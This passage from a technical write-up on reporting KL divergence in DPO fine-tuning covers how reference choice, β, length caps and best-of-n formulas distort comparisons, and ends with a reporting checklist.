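A mismatch in the reference is harder to notice, because two papers may use the same base model and dataset. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on HH, and an appendix to the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues also shows DPO results for that model and dataset. But the reference is the model after fine-tuning, and groups that fine-tune separately will get different weights. Lee and colleagues trained their reference for one epoch on the chosen responses, using the chat template of Gemma's instruction-tuned version. The appendix doesn't describe its reference.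 A reference that has already learned most of the preferred style leaves less for DPO to change, so the same final policy could have a KL of 5 nats from one reference and 30 from another. If the groups shared their responses and reference weights, this comparison would move to the convertible class.

TR-DPO, which Lee and colleagues compare with their method, updates the reference during training. One version replaces it with the current policy every 128 steps. KL measured from the latest reference would drop to zero at every replacement, however far the policy had moved in total, so a fair comparison with ordinary DPO must use the original reference.

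### Equal β does not rescue a comparison

Within a single experiment, the final KL depends on β, as in the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues. This is the best argument for using β as a common scale across studies, since it suggests that two policies trained with β = 0.05 might have moved by similar amounts.

This hope fails even for policies that reach the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. Suppose the rewards of the reference's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The optimal policy reweights these responses by exp(r/β), which raises the mean reward by s²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. Its KL is

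KL(π‖π_ref) = s²/(2β²)

At β = 0.1, the KL is 50 nats if s = 1 but 12.5 nats if s = 0.5. The same β therefore gives the same KL only when rewards vary by the same amount among each reference's responses. That variation depends on the task, the people or models that labelled the data, and the reference.

Actual runs also stop before the optimum. Song et al. used β = 0.05 for both model sizes and both methods, yet the resulting KLs ranged from 27 to 69 nats. Ahrabian et al. and Lee et al. also included this β in their searches, but with different models, learning rates and batch sizes.

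β isn't comparable across loss functions either. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, generally reached lower KL at the same β. In ε-DPO, β changes throughout training. With ε = 0.01, each pair can lower β by about 1%, and the average over the batch becomes the starting point for the next step. If every pair lowered it, β would fall by 63% in 100 steps. The initial setting would then reveal little about the penalty during most of the run.

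### What measurement errors do to overoptimization curves

Researchers often plot quality against KL to find where further optimization starts to do harm. The horizontal axis is usually d = √KL rather than KL. In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues fitted win rates with a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work on reward models:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and b is unrelated to DPO's β. When b is positive, the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve, so the data support the square-root scale more strongly than the exact formula.

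Differences in KL look smaller on this axis because d grows with the square root of KL. Doubling the measured KL moves a model only 41% further along. The larger Pythia model of Song and colleagues has 54% more KL than the smaller one, but would be only 24% further to the right, at 8.3 instead of 6.7.

An error that multiplies every KL by the same factor is impossible to detect from the quality of the fit. If all values are too high by a factor c, a new curve with

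a' = (a + ½ · b · log c)/√c and b' = b/√c

passes through the shifted points exactly as well as the old curve passed through the original ones. The peak has the same height but appears at c times the KL. For example, a peak at 25 nats would appear at 50 nats if every measurement were twice too high. Someone who used the peak as a KL budget would then allow twice as much divergence as intended. The same thing happens if one study plots nats per token and another plots nats per response, even if all responses have the same length.

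Errors that differ between models also distort the curve's shape. Suppose three policies have true KLs of 10, 40 and 90 nats, and a length cap removes 0, 10 and 45 nats from the estimates because the policies that moved furthest also write the longest responses. Their positions on a square-root KL axis change from 3.2, 6.3 and 9.5 to 3.2, 5.5 and 6.7. This compresses the right side of the curve, so any decline in quality looks steeper and seems to begin earlier.

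Sampling noise matters much less. Under the normal approximation, the KL estimate has a standard deviation of √(2·KL/n). Dividing by 2√KL converts this to the d axis and gives 1/√(2n), which doesn't depend on the KL. With one response to each of 256 fixed prompts, the horizontal error is about 0.04 at every point on the curve, provided the KL isn't close to zero. In the example above, the length cap moved the last policy by 2.8, more than 60 times as much. Agreeing on a protocol would therefore improve comparisons between these curves more than drawing larger samples would.

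A newer scaling law also depends on the KL being in nats per response. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in reward from M preference comparisons can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The TL;DR preference dataset has 92,900 training pairs, so the second term in the minimum is at most 12.1 nats. Both Pythia models are far beyond this, and the bound would be the same at 45 nats as at 69. Below the limit, doubling the measured KL raises the bound by 41%. The model assumes that all knowledge of the rewards comes from the comparisons, whereas a language model also draws on its pretraining. The experiments tested the law by optimizing against separate reward models, so its fit to DPO runs remains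 an open question.

### Best-of-n points are often calculated

In plots that compare DPO with best-of-n sampling, the KL values for DPO are measured, while those for best-of-n usually come from the earlier formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. The formula is convenient because best-of-n has no next-token probabilities of its own, so one can't compute k1 just by running its responses through a model.

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference, let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single response from the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, u has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 must all score lower. The log-ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1) · log u. The mean of log u under this density is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

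The derivation assumes that no two responses tie, so the formula gives only an upper bound when ties or repeated responses are common. For example, if the reference produces only two responses, each half the time, the best of 128 is almost always the better one. The true KL is then about log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.86. Ties should be rare for long responses with a finely graded reward, but they can matter for short answers graded only as right or wrong.

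The best-of-n KL calculated from the formula has no sampling error and doesn't depend on the prompts or a length cap. Ties make the formula overstate the KL, which puts best-of-n points too far right. A DPO value measured with a length cap is a lower bound, so its point is too far left. Both errors make DPO look more efficient relative to best-of-n than it is. If the n responses are sampled from the reference at temperature 0.7, the formula gives the KL from the reference at that temperature, which isn't comparable to a DPO value measured at temperature 1.

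The two methods also cover different KL ranges. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues used the best of 128 responses as a strong baseline for dialogue, which corresponds to at most 3.86 nats. Reaching the smaller Pythia model's 44.90 nats would require n to be almost 10^20, so a best-of-n curve would have to be extrapolated to that distance.

### A reporting checklist

A report of a DPO model's KL should include:

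1. The exact policy and reference checkpoints, β, the number of training epochs and the number of seeds.
2. The prompt dataset and split, the number of prompts and the chat template.
3. The temperature, top-p, top-k and any minimum length, and whether scoring used raw or rescaled probabilities.
4. The length cap, the share of responses that reached it and whether unfinished responses stayed in the average.
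5. The direction of the KL, the estimator, any caps on its values and the software that scored each model.
6. The mean in nats per response, its standard error across prompts and the mean response length in tokens.
7. Quality scores for the same responses, with the numbers behind every plotted point.
8. A file with the responses, their token IDs and both models' log-probabilities for each token.

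The essentials, apart from the file, fit in a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "Reverse KL from the fine-tuned checkpoint was 31.2 ± 0.6 nats per response (k1, one response to each of 1,000 test prompts, temperature 1, no filtering). Responses averaged 142 tokens. 1.5% of them reached the 1,024-token cap, and we kept them in the average. We scored both models with the same software in 32-bit precision."
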